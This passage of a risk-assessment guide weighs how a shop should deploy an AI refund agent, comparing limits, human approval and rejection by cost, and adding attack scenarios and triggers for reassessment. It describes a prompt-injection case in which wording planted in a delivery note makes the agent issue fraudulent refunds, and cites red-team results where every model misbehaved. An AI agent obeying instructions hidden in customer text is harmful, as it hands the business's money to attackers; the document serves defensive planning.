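- **Restrict its permissions.** The agent can refund only the current customer, and at most €25. Employees handle everything else. Assume that 60% of refunds, right or wrong, fall under the limit, and that the wrong ones cost €15 on average. The saving is €240.
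- **Require approval.** An employee checks every refund, which takes half as long as issuing one by hand. Assume that this stops 90% of the wrong refunds. The saving is €200.
- **Reject the plugin.** Employees continue to issue every refund, so the shop saves nothing and adds no new risk.

The next table shows the daily saving minus the loss from wrong refunds, with all other inputs as in the base case. The best option for each fault rate is in bold.

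| Fault rate | Deploy | Restrict | Require approval | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **€247** | €206 | €185 | €0 |
| 1% | €94 | **€171** | €169 | €0 |
| 2% | −€213 | €102 | **€139** | €0 |
| 10% | −€2,664 | −€449 | −€106 | **€0** |

Unlimited deployment is best up to a fault rate of about 0.67%, restriction from there to about 1%, approval from there to about 6.5%, and rejection above that. The shop therefore needs to know only which of these ranges the plugin's fault rate falls in.

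The value of approval depends heavily on how many wrong refunds the employees stop. If they stopped only half, approval would lose €106 a day at a fault rate of 2%, and restriction would be the best option. The car industry's handbook is also cautious about human checks and, according to Quality Digest, never gives human inspection in a factory a detection rating better than 6. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight for large refunds, at least until a company is confident in its agent. The shop could combine the two safeguards by letting the agent issue small refunds and requiring approval for larger ones.

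### Adding deliberate attacks

At a fault rate of 0.5%, the table supports deploying the plugin without limits, but it includes only accidental faults. The shop cannot estimate losses from attacks by multiplying a past frequency by a cost, because attackers adapt and there is no history of attacks on an agent that has not launched. The shop's records of refund fraud are still useful, because they show what people already try and how much they usually take.

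For attacks that have not happened yet, the shop needs *scenarios*, which describe who the attacker is, how they get in, which permissions they use and what would stop them. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) bases its security assessments on ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques drawn from real incidents and demonstrations by security researchers. The shop could go through such a list and ask which techniques would work against each component in its inventory.

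Suppose an attacker finds wording for a delivery note that makes the agent issue a refund. Over one weekend, before anyone notices, the attacker obtains 150 refunds of €200 each and keeps the goods. The shop loses €30,000. With the €25 limit, the same 150 refunds would cost €3,750, or €26,250 less.

The shop can then compare this with the price of the limit, which in the base case is €41 a day in earnings relative to unlimited deployment, or about €15,000 a year. The limit is worth having if the shop expects such an attack more often than about once every 21 months. Nobody can calculate how often attacks will happen, but the finance manager can judge whether that rate seems plausible. Since attackers made every model in the Gray Swan competition misbehave, restriction looks like the better choice even at a fault rate of 0.5%.

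The limit leaves some risk, as would other safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* notes that even separating untrusted text from an agent's actions reduces the risk without removing it. Kressel and colleagues call what remains *residual risk*, which an organisation has to accept or manage in another way, for example through insurance. The shop could also cap the agent's total daily refunds and have the host alert an employee when refunds reach half that cap.

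### When to repeat the assessment

As Barsalou notes, an FMEA is a living document, and a team should update it after the product changes or a customer complains. For the refund agent, the following events should trigger a new assessment.

| Trigger | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new version of a tool, or a change to its schema or defaults | The failure modes, using new contract tests |
| A new model, or new instructions for the current one | The rate of false answers, using the shop's own fault tests |
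| A higher refund limit or a wider permission | The severity ratings and the attack scenarios |
| A new source of text from outsiders, such as product reviews | The attack scenarios |
| A measured fault rate above 1%, or twice as many lookups | The expected loss and the choice between restriction and approval |
| A wrong refund, a near miss or a newly published attack | The list of failure modes and the checks that missed it |
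| A new owner, supplier or contract for any component | The inventory and the fallbacks |

Because a hosted plugin can change without warning, the shop should also repeat the assessment on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Between assessments, one named employee should receive all release notes, test results and complaints about the agent, and have the authority to stop it from issuing refunds until a new assessment is complete.
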